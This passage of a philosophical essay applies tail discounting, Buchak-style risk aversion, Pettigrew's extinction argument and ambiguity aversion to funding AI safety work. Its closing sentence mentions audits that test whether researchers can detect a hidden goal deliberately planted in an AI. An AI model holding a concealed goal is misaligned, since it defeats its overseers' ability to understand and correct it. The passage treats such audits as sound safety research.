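A more careful version, tail discounting, ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and gives almost no weight to the extremes at both ends. With a cut-off of one in 10,000, it would remove only a very small part of a 5% chance of extinction. It would also count the $1 million donation almost in full, because moving a hundred-millionth of the probability from extinction to survival changes the part of the ranking that remains. Greaves and colleagues observe that people who ignore work like Evie's have to apply the cut-off to the difference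 she makes, not to the outcomes themselves. Tail discounting still has a serious flaw because, as Kosonen notes, a clever trader could get someone who follows it to pay for something they could have kept for free.

### Discounting singly or together

In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) argues that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine longtermism. She considers three arguments that it does, one of which is that existential risks are negligibly small. This conflicts with estimates like Ord's 1 in 10 for AI. Another is that there would be too few future people once we ignore unlikely possibilities such as space settlement and digital minds. She replies that even modest assumptions about life on Earth leave enough future people.

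She takes the third argument most seriously. From a donor's point of view, catastrophe either happens or doesn't regardless of their donation in nearly all possible futures, and the donation changes the outcome in only a tiny fraction of them. If the donor ignores that fraction, the donation is worthless.

Kosonen answers with an asteroid that is heading for Earth. Suppose 100,000 defence systems could fire at it, and each has an independent one-in-20,000 chance of hitting. If they all fire, the chance of at least one hit is

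1 − (1 − 1/20,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

But each crew's chance is below Buffon's cut-off. If firing has even a small downside, every crew that considers only its own chance will decline to fire, and the asteroid will almost certainly hit.

Kosonen concludes that a sensible rule for discounting very small probabilities must let people consider what they can achieve together. Under such a rule, the people working to prevent existential catastrophe can probably make a non-negligible difference, so the case for their work still holds. If nobody can find such a rule, she thinks that is a reason to reject this kind of discounting. This last step is less decisive, because the alternatives to discounting also have serious problems.

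It is also unclear which people should count as acting together. A donor belongs to the group of all AI safety donors, but also to the group who gave $1 million last Tuesday, and one group's chance of making a difference might be above the cut-off while the other's is below it. For choices over time, Pruss (2022) similarly suggests applying the discounting to whole policies instead of single decisions. If a seat belt has a one-in-ten-million chance of saving someone's life on each trip, a driver might ignore that chance every time. Over 50,000 trips, however, the chance is about 0.5%, which is easily high enough to justify wearing the belt.

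Thinking collectively helps to distinguish AI safety from the mugging. If a million people paid the mugger, they would have hardly any more chance of a reward than one person, because his story is true for all of them or for none. A thousand donations of $1 million to AI safety could achieve roughly a thousand times as much as one. But the outcomes of those donations are still partly linked, because if no method of alignment can work, all the alignment research will fail, however many people fund it.

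### Aversion to risk

So far a one-in-100 chance of saving 100 people has counted the same as saving one person for certain. Many people prefer the certainty, and the philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory on which that can be rational. Her theory gives extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function *r* of the probability of getting at least that much. With

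r(p) = p¹·⁵,

a 50% chance of 100 units and otherwise nothing is worth about 35 units, because 0.5¹·⁵ ≈ 0.35.

The effect on AI safety depends on what a person is averse to. Suppose the world will be worth 100 units if it avoids catastrophe and nothing if it doesn't, and the chance of catastrophe is 5%. Three projects have the same expected value:

| Project | Expected gain | Gain if averse to risk in how the world goes | Gain if averse to risk in one's own impact |
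|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 4% | 1 | 1.47 | 0.1 |
| Add 1 unit whatever happens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Create a 1% chance of an extra 100 units in a world without catastrophe | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Someone who worries about how badly the world might go should value preventing catastrophe even more than expected value suggests, for the same reason that cautious people buy insurance. But a person whose worry is wasting their own effort should choose the safe project, and would count the $1 million donation's 80 expected lives as only 0.008.

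Greaves and colleagues think that aversion to risk in one's own impact conflicts with wanting the world to go well. In one example, Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project that saves two people but does a little harm, or a risky one that saves either nobody or four people. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If both choose the risky project, they are certain to save four people in total. But each dislikes the chance of personally saving nobody, so both choose the safe one, and together they save four people with some needless harm. This is a strong objection to choosing safer causes merely to be sure of having helped, but not to choosing bed nets on the grounds that they save more lives on average.

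Caution about how the world goes can point away from preventing extinction too. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers futures that last a billion years and are either very happy or utterly miserable. A unit here is one year of very happy human life, and the weights use the same *r* as before:

| | Long happy future | Long miserable future |
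|---|---|---|
| Value | 10¹⁹ | −10¹⁹ |
| Probability | one in 100,000 | one in 10 million |
| Contribution to expected value | 10¹⁴ | −10¹² |
| Contribution when averse to risk | about 3 × 10¹¹ | about −1.5 × 10¹² |

The happy future outweighs the miserable one by 100 to one in expectation, but with moderate risk aversion the miserable one counts for nearly five times as much as the happy one. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, so on these numbers Pettigrew's theory ranks a charity that works towards a painless end to humanity above one that prevents extinction. He takes no position on whether to accept this conclusion or reject one of the assumptions behind it.

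Pettigrew also asks whose attitude to risk should decide. Buchak holds that people who choose for a stranger should assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. Pettigrew thinks that is too strict but agrees that cautious people's attitudes deserve extra weight. He imagines a climber leading seven others who are roped to her. If three of the eight would rather turn back than risk serious injury, he thinks she should turn back, even though the other five would go on.

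*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply in *The Monist*, objects that people's choices today affect who will exist later and their attitudes to risk. It adds that even a very cautious person might do better to reduce the dangers future people will face than to prevent those people from existing. This is a persuasive answer to the alarming conclusion, but it leaves part of Pettigrew's reasoning intact. The miserable future he describes could come about through a small oligarchy enslaving everyone else, so a cautious person who accepts his numbers has a reason to prioritize preventing a cruel and permanent power grab over preventing extinction.

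### Aversion to ambiguity

People may also dislike not knowing what the probabilities are, which economists call ambiguity aversion. One simple rule is to calculate an option's expected value at both ends of the plausible range of probabilities, then give more weight to the lower result.

Suppose nobody knows how well a safeguard works. It might cut the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points or by nothing, so its expected benefit is somewhere between 0 and 2 units. Someone who gives three-quarters of the weight to the lower figure values it at

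0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5,

and prefers a safe project worth 1 unit.

Suppose people know that a safeguard halves the danger but not how large the danger is, with estimates from 1% to 20%. Without the safeguard, the world's expected value is between 80 and 99 units, and this person values that range at 84.75. With it, the range is 90 to 99.5, which they value at about 92.4. The safeguard is therefore worth about 7.6 units to them, compared with 5.25 for someone who uses the midpoint of each range. Dislike of ambiguity is thus a reason to favour measures that reliably reduce a poorly understood danger, and a reason against measures whose own effects nobody understands. Much of AI safety research has effects that nobody understands, so a donor with this attitude has good reason to prefer projects that can show results early, such as tests of whether an audit finds a hidden goal that researchers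 have planted.
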